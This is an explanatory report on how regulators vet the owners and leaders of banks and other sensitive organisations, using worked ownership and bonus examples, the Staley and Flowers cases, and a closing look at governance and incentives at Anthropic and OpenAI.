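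If the state fund owns 40% of the vehicle but does not control it, the supervisor multiplies the stakes under the EU guidelines. The fund's indirect stake is 40% of 20%, or 8%, so it needs no approval unless it has significant influence. In a longer chain, the supervisor keeps multiplying at each level until the result falls below 10%. The supervisor checks for control first, so an investor can't reduce its percentage by putting several wholly owned companies between itself and the bank.

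The 8% figure is right only if the state fund lacks control of the vehicle. If the other 60% of the vehicle belongs to hundreds of passive investors, a 40% owner may in practice decide how the vehicle votes. A supervisor could then reasonably treat the state fund as holding the vehicle's full 20% stake.

Not every national supervisor calculates an investor's indirect holding by multiplying the stakes along the ownership chain. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Guidelines on the Prudential Assessment of Acquisitions* (2017) records that the Czech National Bank refused to. The EBA's *Peer review report on ESAs guidelines on qualifying holdings* later concluded that the method had proved useful and urged the remaining supervisors to adopt it promptly, so that investors in cross-border deals would face the same test everywhere.

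The FCA's *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control* (2024) explains that Britain replaced the EU guidelines with its own from 1 November 2024. The PRA's version follows control up the chain of ownership. In its worked example, an investor that owns 20% of the top company without controlling it does not count as a controller of the bank. This difference from the EU does not affect the invented company, where 8% is too little to require approval anyway. But if the vehicle held 30 million shares, a 40% owner would have 12% under the EU guidelines and need approval, while in Britain it would need approval only if it had significant influence.

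The American rules for companies that control banks are the strictest here. Under them, owning 25% of the vehicle's voting shares is enough to control it, so a state fund with 40% would count as holding the vehicle's entire stake. Giving up its votes might not change this, because the fund would still own 40% of the equity, and owning more than a third creates a presumption of control.

The next table combines these results. The US entries are for a listed company with a single class of shares.

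| Investor | EU | Britain | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each founder | Yes, with 26.3% of votes | Yes, with 26.3% of votes | Yes, with 26.3% |
| Investment fund | Only with significant influence | Only with significant influence | No, with 9%, unless it has other ties |
| Vehicle | Yes, with 20% of capital | Yes, with 20% of capital | Yes, with 20% |
| State fund with 40% of the vehicle | No, with 8% | No, without control | Yes, with 20% |
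| State fund with 60% of the vehicle | Yes, with 20% | Yes, through control | Yes, with 20% |

An investor who needs approval then has to answer questions about its reputation, finances and plans.

### Suppliers and lenders without shares

Suppose the AI company spends $10 billion a year, including $4 billion paid to the cloud provider from which it rents most of its computing power. It has also borrowed $5 billion from a lender whose contract lets it veto the choice of chief executive. Neither the provider nor the lender owns shares in the company, but either could probably do more to change its plans than the fund with its 9% stake.

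Both fall outside the European and British tests. EU law requires a holding, and the British statute covers only people whose shares or votes give them significant influence. The PRA does treat a supplier of important services or intellectual property as potentially influential, but only if it also has shares or votes. A cloud provider with 1% of the shares might therefore need approval, while one with no shares would not. Even the provider with 1% could argue that its influence comes from its contract rather than its shares.

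In the US, large business relationships and vetoes count only if the investor holds at least 5% of a class of voting shares. The exception is a contract that lets an outsider direct a firm's general management or core policies, as a managing partner might, which counts even if the outsider holds no shares. An ordinary contract for computing power would not qualify, and a veto over one appointment probably wouldn't either.

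A practical reason for leaving most contracts out is that every bank depends on its electricity company and its landlord, and examining the owners of both would take a lot of work for little benefit. But a company that can get enough computing power from only two or three suppliers is in a weaker position, because it can't easily leave a supplier that makes demands.

US rules are stricter for lenders that want the option of becoming shareholders. The Federal Reserve treats convertible loans and share options as already used, and where the number of shares depends on a formula, it assumes the maximum. If the lender could convert its loan into 12 million new ordinary shares, it would count as owning 12 million out of 112 million, or 10.7%. Together with its veto over the chief executive, that would create a presumption of control. The lender could avoid this presumption by giving up the right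 to convert and keeping the veto.

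## Checking a leader's honesty and competence

To find out whether a leader is honest and competent, the assessor usually starts with a questionnaire, checks official records, asks past employers for references, may hold an interview, and then judges the whole file. In banking, the firm does most of this work before the regulator sees anything. The ECB treats these checks as primarily the bank's responsibility, according to JD Supra's *European Central Bank Finalizes Guide on Fitness and Propriety Assessments*.

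### From questionnaire to interview

The questionnaire covers the candidate's career, convictions, debts, other posts and ties to the firm. Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers* reports that the ECB updated its version in 2021 to clarify what banks must send.

A candidate can lie on the form, but the lie itself can count against them. The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* includes, among the matters for assessors to consider, whether the person has always been truthful with regulators. Someone who discloses a ten-year-old fine may well get through. If they hide it and the regulator finds out, the lie will probably do more damage than the fine would have.

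Withholding part of the truth can be as bad as lying. In *Allen v FCA* (2014), a man who wanted to discredit someone else gave the regulator a partial, redacted copy of a High Court judgment, having removed the judge's criticism of him. The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the FCA's decisions, upheld his ban.

Assessors can check the candidate's answers against official records, including criminal records, insolvency registers and the files of other regulators. Companies House, Britain's company registrar, uses similar sources to vet the agents who verify identities and file documents for companies. It may compare an application with public registers and information from law enforcement, according to its *Fit and proper criteria for Authorised Corporate Service Providers* (2026). Records are cheap to search and hard to dispute, but they cover only what an authority has already noticed,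 and foreign records can be difficult to get.

References can reveal misconduct that never reached a court. British financial firms must ask for references covering the past six years, and a former employer must also disclose older misconduct if it was serious enough. The FCA wants assessors to consider whether an employer dismissed the candidate or asked them to resign. If the former employer tells the truth, this would catch a finance chief who misled the auditors and left quietly.

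The ECB interviews new chief executives and chairs of banks that head their groups. It interviews other candidates when it has doubts about them. An interviewer who knows banking can find out in an hour whether a candidate understands how a bank loses money, but is unlikely to uncover a well-hidden fraud in that time.

### What the assessor looks for

The FCA lists 16 matters that bear on honesty, integrity and reputation, and several fall well short of proven wrongdoing. They include settling a civil lawsuit, answering questions in an investigation, and managing a business that became insolvent within a year of the person leaving. None of them leads to automatic rejection. A turnaround specialist, for example, will have worked at several insolvent companies for good reasons.

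The FCA's *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria* also cover competence and financial soundness. Assessors judge competence by looking at training, experience and whether the person has enough time for the role. They judge financial soundness by checking for unpaid court judgments and bankruptcies. Being poor does not count against a candidate, and the FCA does not normally ask for a statement of what they own.

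The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) covers many of the same points under experience and reputation, but gives time commitment its own heading. EU law limits directors of large banks to one executive post and two non-executive posts, or four non-executive posts. Several posts in one group count as one, and seats on charity boards do not count.

A candidate can be within the legal limit on directorships and still not have enough time. Suppose a candidate runs a company full-time, which takes 220 days a year, and sits on two bank boards that need 40 days each. Together these commitments take 300 working days, but a year has only about 250. A bank in trouble will need even more of its directors' time, so an assessor should ask which other commitments the candidate could drop.

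Independence of mind is harder to measure. The EBA and ESMA's *Final report on guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2021) defines the concept (ESMA is the EU's securities markets agency). A director needs the courage to challenge colleagues' proposals and the ability to resist groupthink. A director who is formally independent, meaning they have no significant ties to the bank, may still agree with everything the chief executive proposes. Conflicts of interest can also weaken independence of mind, but they are easier to document. Evidence of courage comes mainly from the minutes of earlier boards, if they are accurate, or from people who served on those boards.

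The ECB also considers individual accountability. If a candidate sat on the board of a bank that later turned out to have serious failings, it asks what they knew and did about them. A clean personal record is less reassuring if the candidate spent five years on a board that ignored repeated warnings.

### Fixed bars for people who handle pathogens

The United States takes a simpler approach to people who work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and ricin. Before they get access, they complete a form and give their fingerprints for a "security risk assessment", in which the FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases for anything that would legally bar them.

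Congress wrote most of those bars into law after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. They exclude anyone who:

- has a conviction, or is under indictment, for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses illegal drugs
- is in the country unlawfully
- is a citizen of a country that the US designates a state sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent resident
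- has been committed to a mental institution, or found mentally incompetent by a court
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation.

Health or agriculture officials must refuse anyone covered by one of these bars, but they can choose whether to refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

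The check extends to people who own or control a private laboratory. In a company, this means anyone with at least half of the shares or votes, and managers responsible for the pathogens or for the staff who handle them. An investor with 49% and no such role therefore does not have to pass the check, although a junior technician does. Government laboratories and public universities do not need a check as institutions, but their staff do.

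Fixed bars can produce odd results. Suppose a scientist sold some cannabis at 19, pleaded guilty to a crime that carried a maximum of two years, and got probation. The scientist is still barred after thirty years of spotless work, because the bar depends on the maximum sentence for the crime. Another scientist who falsified safety records at three laboratories and lost all three jobs would pass, because they were never prosecuted.

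Some of the bars are also hard to enforce. Databases show arrests for drug offences but not drug use, so a drug user with no record passes unless they admit their use on the form. Since 2013, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have also had to judge for themselves whether staff are suitable, both before and after giving them access, somewhat as nuclear plants do.

Even so, the FBI's list suits its purpose reasonably well. It has to cover thousands of technicians and students, most of whom will never lead an organization, and a laboratory can't wait a year for each one to be checked.

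### Nevada's casino investigations

Nevada investigates far fewer people in far greater depth. State law requires an applicant for a casino licence to be of good character, honesty and integrity, and to have no past activities, reputation, habits or associations that threaten the public interest. The applicant must prove all this, and the Nevada Gaming Commission can refuse a licence for any cause it considers reasonable.

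Applicants disclose their careers, arrests, lawsuits, business interests and personal finances. Agents of the Gaming Control Board then go through years of tax returns and bank statements, trace where the money for the investment came from, and interview business partners and former spouses. They travel abroad if the applicant has done business there. Investigations often take six months to a year, and complicated ones take longer.

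The applicant pays in advance for the agents' time and travel, and pays more if the money runs out. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, two agents who each spent 1,000 hours on a case would cost $300,000 before travel, lawyers and accountants. The state gets a thorough investigation without charging taxpayers. However, the bill could put off an honest applicant with modest means, while a rich applicant with something to hide can afford it. The agents also have little reason to stop early, since the applicant is paying.

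Frank Sinatra's gambling licence shows how much weight Nevada gives to a person's associations. In 1963 the state moved against the singer for letting Sam Giancana, a Chicago mobster whom it had banned from casinos, stay at his lodge on Lake Tahoe. Sinatra gave up the licence. He later applied again, and in 1981, after a long investigation and a hearing, the state's gaming commission approved him. A list of disqualifying convictions would not have helped officials decide either case. The discretion they used instead also lets them reach opposite conclusions about similar people, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they had good reasons.

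### Old convictions, unproven allegations and private life

Most financial regulators weigh evidence as Nevada does but investigate much less. The FCA judges a conviction by much the same factors as a breach of its rules, and also considers how the person explains it. It pays particular attention to dishonesty, financial crime, violence and sexual offences. For these roles, it can even consider "spent" convictions, which British law lets people withhold from most employers after a time. All this assumes that past conduct helps predict future conduct, which is more plausible for a fraud three years ago than for a fight at university.

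Unproven allegations are more difficult. Ignoring them protects people who are good at avoiding prosecution, but believing them lets anyone block a candidate by making a false allegation. The FCA doesn't expect firms to investigate trivial or implausible allegations about someone's private life. For more serious ones, it accepts that firms will often rely on findings by courts, regulators and other official bodies, but expects them to at least consider asking the person for an explanation. The FCA does not limit itself in the same way.

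An allegation's weight also depends on who has to prove what. The FCA must show that its case is more likely true than not to ban someone, but it can approve a senior manager only if it is satisfied that the person is fit and proper. Suppose a former partner accused a candidate of fraud and the two settled out of court, with no admission. If the documents support both sides equally, the FCA could not use the allegation to ban the candidate, but it could reasonably withhold approval.

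Private conduct can count against someone even when they are unlikely to repeat it at work. The FCA gives the examples of abusing a position of trust and exploiting other people's vulnerabilities. It also considers whether the conduct is so serious that letting the person work in finance could undermine public confidence in regulation. A prison sentence, even a suspended one, will probably meet that standard, though the age of the sentence and any rehabilitation also matter.

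Public confidence is the least predictable of these criteria, since it depends on how people would react to something they may never hear about. The FCA seems to recognise this. It says firms may reasonably omit public confidence as a separate criterion, because the regulator is better placed to judge it.

### Jes Staley and the letter to the regulator

Jes Staley was chief executive of the British bank Barclays from 2015 to 2021. Before that he spent more than 30 years at the American bank JPMorgan, where he ran the private bank that had the financier Jeffrey Epstein as a client. When American authorities arrested Epstein for sex trafficking in July 2019, newspapers wrote about Epstein's connection to Staley. The FCA asked Barclays what it had done to satisfy itself that the relationship was proper.

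Barclays replied by letter on 8 October 2019, stating that Staley had confirmed he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein, and that their last contact was "well before" he joined Barclays in 2015. Staley had not written the letter, but he had read a near-final draft and approved it. The Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) reproduces the letter in full.

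Both statements were wrong. The following month JPMorgan told the FCA that it had found relevant documents, and the FCA obtained more than 1,200 emails. In them Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The two were still in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment in October 2015.

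The FCA's case concerned only what Staley had let Barclays tell the regulator, and did not allege that he took part in Epstein's crimes or knew about them. The tribunal therefore asked whether he knew the statements were inaccurate, whether he was aware that they might mislead the FCA, and whether it was unreasonable to take that risk. Staley conceded that taking the risk was unreasonable if the FCA could prove he was aware of it.

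Staley's main defence was that the letter answered the narrower question of whether he or Barclays had known of Epstein's crimes or been involved in them. He also said that other people had drafted it and that the bank's general counsel thought it would meet the FCA's needs. The Upper Tribunal rejected these arguments. The statements would have been untrue even if the question had been narrower. The general counsel had relied on Staley's own account, which consistently played down the friendship, and had told Staley that he must decide for himself whether the wording was accurate.

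The tribunal concluded that Staley had acted recklessly and therefore without integrity. In British financial regulation, a finding that someone lacked integrity does not require proof of dishonesty. The tribunal accepted that there was no evidence he had lacked integrity at any other time in his career. It also criticised the FCA for keeping inadequate records of its calls with the chair of Barclays, which made it harder to establish what the FCA had asked.

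The FCA had proposed a fine of £1,812,800. The tribunal left out deferred shares that Barclays had since cancelled, which reduced the base figure to £1,006,642.65, and agreed to add 10% because regulators had already fined Staley in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) set the fine at £1,107,306.92 and banned him from senior management and other roles with significant influence in regulated financial firms.

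The case also exposes a weakness in how regulators gather evidence. The FCA relied on Barclays, which in turn relied on Staley. Barclays searched its own records, but only for signs that Epstein had been a client, and the revealing emails were at JPMorgan, a previous employer of Staley's. The FCA had the power to demand those emails, which Barclays lacked, but because of the letter it saw no need to look further. If investigations in the US had not led JPMorgan to the emails, the FCA might well have closed the matter on the basis of the letter.

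### How Paul Flowers became chair of a bank

Paul Flowers was a Methodist minister and local councillor with almost no banking experience. In 2010 he became chair of the Co-operative Bank, which belonged to a British group of customer-owned businesses. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, approved him.

Clive Adamson, the FSA official responsible for the decision, defended it to MPs in January 2014. In the Treasury Committee's transcript of his evidence, *Project Verde* (2014), he says that two relatively junior officials interviewed Flowers in 2009, when he joined the board as an ordinary director. Before Flowers became chair, Adamson and two colleagues met him once more for 60 to 90 minutes, although the FSA's procedures did not require them to.

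They discussed how Flowers would run the board, how he would work with the chief executive and the bank's problems, including its capital. Flowers seemed to understand the general issues but admitted he did not have a firm grasp of the technical detail. Adamson agreed with an MP that he had never seen a more technically ignorant candidate for such a post.

Adamson approved Flowers anyway because the bank had an unruly board of 22 people and needed someone who could control it. He argued that a chair runs the board, not the bank. To make up for Flowers's lack of expertise, the two men agreed on two deputy chairs, one with experience in banking and the other in insurance. Flowers suggested who they should be.

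The FSA checked criminal records and regulatory history. It did not ask for references or find out whether the Co-op had taken any, according to The Irish Times' *Co-op regulator leaves MPs incredulous*. The Co-op's own selection was no more thorough. The Independent's *'Psychometric tests' landed Co-op Bank job for Paul Flowers* reported that Flowers had got the job because of psychometric tests. Rodney Baker-Bates, a rival candidate who became a deputy, recalled that his interview had hardly covered banking and that nobody had asked for references.

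In 2013 the bank turned out to be about £1.5 billion short of capital. Flowers stepped down that June. The Treasury Committee's *Uncorrected transcript of oral evidence* (2013) records that in November he told MPs the bank had about £3 billion in assets, when it had £47 billion.

Evidence about the character of Paul Flowers, the former Co-op Bank chair, emerged later. A court fined him £525 in 2014 for possessing cocaine, methamphetamine and ketamine, according to The Grocer. The FCA banned him in 2018, partly for calling a premium-rate chat line on his work phone while he was chair (*Disgraced ex-Co-op Bank chair Paul Flowers jailed for fraud*, 2025). In February 2025 he was jailed for three years for fraud. The CPS (2025) said he had stolen from a vulnerable friend over six years.

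The FSA does not deserve all the blame for this. The misuse of the phone happened after the approval, so no check in 2010 could have found it. Nor did Flowers cause the bank's problems alone. Sir Christopher Kelly, who investigated the near-collapse for the Co-op, traced much of it to a merger with a building society in 2009, before Flowers was chair. The Herald's *Bailey tells MPs Co-op's Flowers pompous* reports that Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, thought Flowers pompous but told MPs that Flowers's fellow directors considered him effective.

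The FSA did know about his ignorance of banking, and approved him anyway. Adamson maintained that the man he met in 2010 was much more articulate than the one MPs saw. That may be true, but a chair who doesn't understand capital can't tell whether a reassuring answer from the chief executive makes sense.

The FSA began to toughen its process in 2010. About one in ten applicants for the posts MPs asked about withdrew between 2008 and 2011, and about one in five over the next three years. According to Adamson, candidates nearly always withdrew when the regulator was inclined to refuse them. The increase suggests that tougher questions had an effect, though the figures don't show whether the right people withdrew.

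### What a skills matrix misses

Adamson's solution relied on the board's collective suitability, with the deputies supplying the knowledge that the chair lacked. Banks commonly check collective suitability with a skills matrix, and the EBA and ESMA guidelines include a template. The board lists the skills it needs, rates each director on each, and looks for gaps to fill through training or recruitment. Here is a simplified matrix for an invented bank, with ratings from 0 (none) to 3 (expert).

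| Skill | Chair, a former mayor | Chief executive | Retired banker | Solicitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a board | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lending and capital | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Law and regulation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Technology | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix shows an obvious gap in technology. Everyone knows a little about it, but nobody could challenge the head of IT over a risky computer migration. Lending looks much better, with two experts and an average of 1.75.

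But one of those experts is the chief executive, whose lending decisions the others are supposed to oversee. If the retired banker leaves, the average falls only to 1.33 and the board still has an expert, but no one else on it can tell whether the chief executive is wrong. A bank should therefore rate its non-executives separately, and again whenever one of them leaves.

The ratings can also be unreliable, because directors often rate themselves and someone who knows little about computer security may not realise how much there is to know. A matrix records whether a director understands lending, but not whether they will speak up or whether the chair will let them.

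On any skills matrix, the two deputy chairs of the Co-operative Bank would have filled the gaps in banking and insurance. Both opposed the bank's attempt to buy more than 600 branches from Lloyds, a much larger bank, and The Independent reports that they resigned over it. Flowers remained as chair without the deputies whose expertise had been one reason for approving him.

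## Examining what leaders stand to gain

An honest and able leader may still take too much risk if they would gain a lot from success but lose little from failure. Assessors therefore also look at leaders' pay, shares and outside interests.

Suppose a bank's chief executive gets 5% of each year's profit, and no bonus in a year of losses. A safe strategy would earn the bank $100 million. A risky one has an 80% chance of earning $200 million and a 20% chance of losing $900 million. The shareholders have $200 million in the bank and can't lose more than that, so the other $700 million of the loss would fall on depositors, lenders or taxpayers. The table gives the average result for each group, before the bank pays the bonus.

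| | Safe strategy | Risky strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's bonus | $5m | $8m |
| Shareholders | $100m | $120m |
| Depositors, lenders and taxpayers | $0 | −$140m |
| Everyone except the chief executive | $100m | −$20m |

The chief executive and the shareholders both do better under the risky strategy, although it destroys value on average. Paying the chief executive in shares instead of a bonus would therefore not remove the incentive to choose it.

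Deferring the bonus might lead the chief executive to choose the safe strategy. Suppose the bank still holds $20 million of the chief executive's earlier bonuses and would cancel them after a big loss. The risky strategy would then cost the chief executive an average of $4 million in cancelled bonuses, cutting its value from $8 million to $4 million. The safe strategy, worth $5 million, would become the better choice.

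### Declarations, recusal and outside posts

Leaders can also have interests outside the firm that conflict with their duties. The first step is usually a declaration of interests, which lists their investments, debts, other posts and close relatives' business ties. British company law also requires directors to declare any interest in a proposed deal before the company enters into it. Declarations let colleagues allow for conflicts of interest and make it riskier to hide them, but they don't remove the conflicts.

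Recusal means that the conflicted person stays out of the discussion and the vote. It works well for isolated decisions, such as renting an office from a director's brother, but badly if a chief executive owns part of the firm's main supplier, because that supplier affects budgets, schedules and products throughout the year. The staff who negotiate with the supplier may also favour it because the chief executive decides their promotions. In a case like this, it is better to make the chief executive sell the stake.

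The EU's cap on outside directorships also prevents some conflicts, but a person can own a large part of another company without holding any post there.

### Deferring bonuses and getting them back

Britain and the EU both require banks to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions could seriously affect the bank's risks. The minimum rises to 60% for very large bonuses. The bank can reduce or cancel the deferred part before paying it, which is called malus. Recovering a bonus already paid is called clawback.

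Britain recently made its rules on deferring bankers' bonuses much looser. Previously, the best-paid senior managers had to wait up to seven years for the last of a bonus, and could not sell shares they received for another six to 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The PRA first proposed five years for senior managers and four for other risk takers, according to the Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025), but eventually chose a minimum of four years for both groups. Bonuses can also begin to pay out sooner. ISS Governance's *October 2025 UK Bankers' Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) describes the overall change as a cut from an effective eight years to four.

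The earlier payments matter as much as the shorter period. Under the old rules for the best-paid, a bank would pay a senior manager with £600,000 of deferred bonus £120,000 a year from the third year to the seventh. Under the new rules, it can pay £150,000 a year from the first year to the fourth. If a scandal broke three and a half years after the award, the bank could cancel £480,000 under the old rules but only £150,000 under the new ones.

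The new rules took effect on 16 October 2025 and apply to performance years that start after that date. For most banks that means bonuses for 2026 onwards. However, A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform* points out that banks may apply some of the changes to earlier bonuses they have not yet paid out. Some executives may therefore get money sooner for decisions they made when the rules were stricter.

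EU law requires banks to defer bonuses for four to five years, and for at least five for directors and senior managers of large banks. It also caps bonuses at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. Britain abolished its version of the cap in 2023.

Deferring bonuses for four years may be too short. The PRA took until 2023 to fine TSB's former chief information officer over the bank's 2018 IT migration, and a bonus awarded in early 2019 on today's British terms could have been fully paid out by early that year. TSB would not have needed to wait for the fine to cut such a bonus, since its customers noticed the failure at once, but bad loans and hidden misconduct can take longer to come to light.

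Banks in Britain must be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after the award, and for up to ten years if the recipient is a senior manager under investigation. But the executive may have spent the money or may fight the claim in court, so withholding a bonus is much easier than recovering one.

### What bank executives gained and lost before 2008

All these rules are based on the idea that pay affects how much risk bankers take. Two well-known studies of the 2008 financial crisis appear to have conflicting findings on whether it does.

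*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) examined the five top executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, the executives received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman from cash bonuses and share sales. Both totals were well above the value of the shares they had held in 2000, so they came out ahead over the whole period. These figures contradict the assumption that the executives lost their fortunes along with their firms, which had led many commentators to conclude that pay could not have encouraged recklessness.

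In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) examined whether almost 100 American banks did better during the crisis if more of their chief executives' wealth had depended on the bank's shares beforehand. Those banks did no better, and there was some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse. The chief executives did not sell shares ahead of the crisis, and there was no evidence that they had hedged against a fall. The chief executives lost at least $30 million each on average, and the median loss was more than $5 million.

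The two sets of figures can both be correct. An executive could have owned $100 million of shares in 2000, sold $150 million over the next seven years as the price rose, and lost the remaining $200 million when the bank failed. Fahlenbrach and Stulz would record the $200 million loss, while Bebchuk and colleagues would record that the executive had taken out $50 million more than the original stake was worth.

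Neither study settles whether pay caused the risk-taking. Bebchuk and colleagues studied two firms that failed, so their figures cannot show whether executives at safer banks cashed out just as much. People also sell shares for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting all their wealth in one company. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude only that bad incentives remain a possible explanation.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz have a much larger sample, but they go too far if they mean that pay was not to blame at all. Someone who lost money on a risk may still have taken it willingly. More importantly, they tested whether chief executives' interests matched those of shareholders. In the invented bank above, shareholders prefer the risky strategy because other people bear most of the loss, so a chief executive with more shares has no reason to be more careful. The result could also mean, as Fahlenbrach and Stulz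 believe, that chief executives made choices they thought were good for shareholders and were surprised by the outcome.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) tested the two explanations at 14 of the largest American financial firms. Their results mostly support Bebchuk and colleagues, although 14 firms is a small sample. Bhagat and Bolton recommend paying executives largely in shares and options that they cannot cash in until two to four years after leaving. This would stop executives from cashing out large sums before the risks become visible, but it would not protect depositors from a gamble that suits shareholders.

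To understand a leader's incentives, an assessor should ask how many shares the person owns, how much money they have already taken out, and how much they would have left if the firm failed.

### Founders, trustees and suppliers at Anthropic

Frontier AI developers don't have to follow the deferral rules for banks, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently had to publish a lot about its owners. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share.

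*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each. At the listing price, each stake was worth about $19.9 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave about $4 billion. If releasing a new model early raised the share price by 5%, each founder's stake would gain about $1 billion, or $200 million counting only the part they plan to keep. Deferring a founder's bonus would hardly matter by comparison.

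The voting power of Anthropic's founders does not depend on how many shares they keep. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote but no right to profits. A company owned by the seven founders holds it. Lichtenberg adds that the share votes in line with the public's split if most of the founders cannot agree, and that it disappears if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days. The special share protects the founders from investors who want faster profits. It would also let them give away nearly all their other shares and still outvote everyone else. A fall in the share price would then cost them very little.

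The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. In practice, the founders decide the other three through the general vote. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company, which is unusual for people who can choose most of a company's board. Releasing a product early or delaying it would therefore not affect them financially.

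The trust's independence has limits, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees often own shares too, so those who can overrule the trustees have a financial interest that the trustees lack. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist who teaches at Harvard. The trustees choose new members, who serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

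As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests with its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. It is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so a member of the public harmed by the company's models could not sue to enforce it.

Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. When it listed, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), five of them already supply it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, also without votes. If Anthropic were a bank in the EU or Britain,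 both stakes would be large enough to need approval.

A supplier that owns shares in its customer benefits twice when the customer grows, but it may also benefit when the customer spends too much. Suppose a supplier owns 10% of an AI company and sells it $1 billion of computing power the company doesn't need, at a profit of $400 million. If the purchase reduces the company's value by the full $1 billion, the supplier loses $100 million on its shares and is still $300 million better off. The supplier would have similar reasons to dislike a long pause in training.

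Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of this falls due within a year of 30 September 2026. Its suppliers also have rights under their contracts. For example, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and Broadcom offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for equipment it supplies. Zinner rightly notes that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

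### OpenAI's foundation and its chief executive

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and owns a large part of it. The foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025.

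The foundation therefore has far more to lose from a fall in OpenAI's value than Anthropic's trustees have from a fall in Anthropic's. A 10% fall would cost the foundation $16.7 billion, about 400 times what it gave away in 2025. Its directors do not own this money personally, but they might reasonably think a richer foundation can do more good, which could make them more reluctant to approve a costly delay. But a body with no financial stake may care too little whether the company survives.

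In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026), a campaigner against the way OpenAI restructured, objects that a special "Class N" share lets OpenAI's foundation control the board even if it sells its 26% holding. But a sale might improve the foundation's incentives, since it would have less reason to worry about the share price.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no direct stake in the company, only what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment in Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now considers the lack of a direct stake a mistake and says it has damaged trust. Altman also described a motive that no declaration of interests would reveal. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would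 be closer to true" and mentioned having the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

Altman's other investments raise more conventional questions. Chang (2026) says in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that OpenAI's confidential application to list its shares is likely to bring those investments more scrutiny. A hostile Chinese article, Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal and The Information. It says his portfolio has more than 80 companies, at least ten of which had deals with OpenAI or were negotiating them. It also reports that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, a category that includes investors such as Microsoft.

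These figures do not show that OpenAI overpaid anyone or that Altman took part in the decisions. But holding no shares in one's own company can make a conflict of interest worse. If a chief executive owns 10% of a supplier and no shares in their own firm, they gain $10 million when the firm overpays that supplier by $100 million, and lose nothing.

### What an assessor could check

An assessor could check a good deal about a listed company's leaders from public documents. Anthropic must disclose its leaders' shareholdings and pay, and any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has a material interest. Its directors and top executives generally have two business days to report buying or selling its shares. Its public charter sets out who elects which directors.

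Nasdaq also requires listed companies to have a clawback policy, but only for incentive pay based on financial results that the company later has to correct. If Anthropic released a dangerous model but its accounts were accurate, this rule would not require it to recover any pay.

OpenAI is harder to examine from outside because it will not list in 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*) and its draft filing remains confidential. The foundation publishes a yearly tax return, but outsiders know about most of Altman's investments only from journalists and court documents. An assessor with a bank supervisor's powers could demand a full list of his investments, compare it with OpenAI's contracts, and read the minutes to see whether he left the room when those contracts were discussed.

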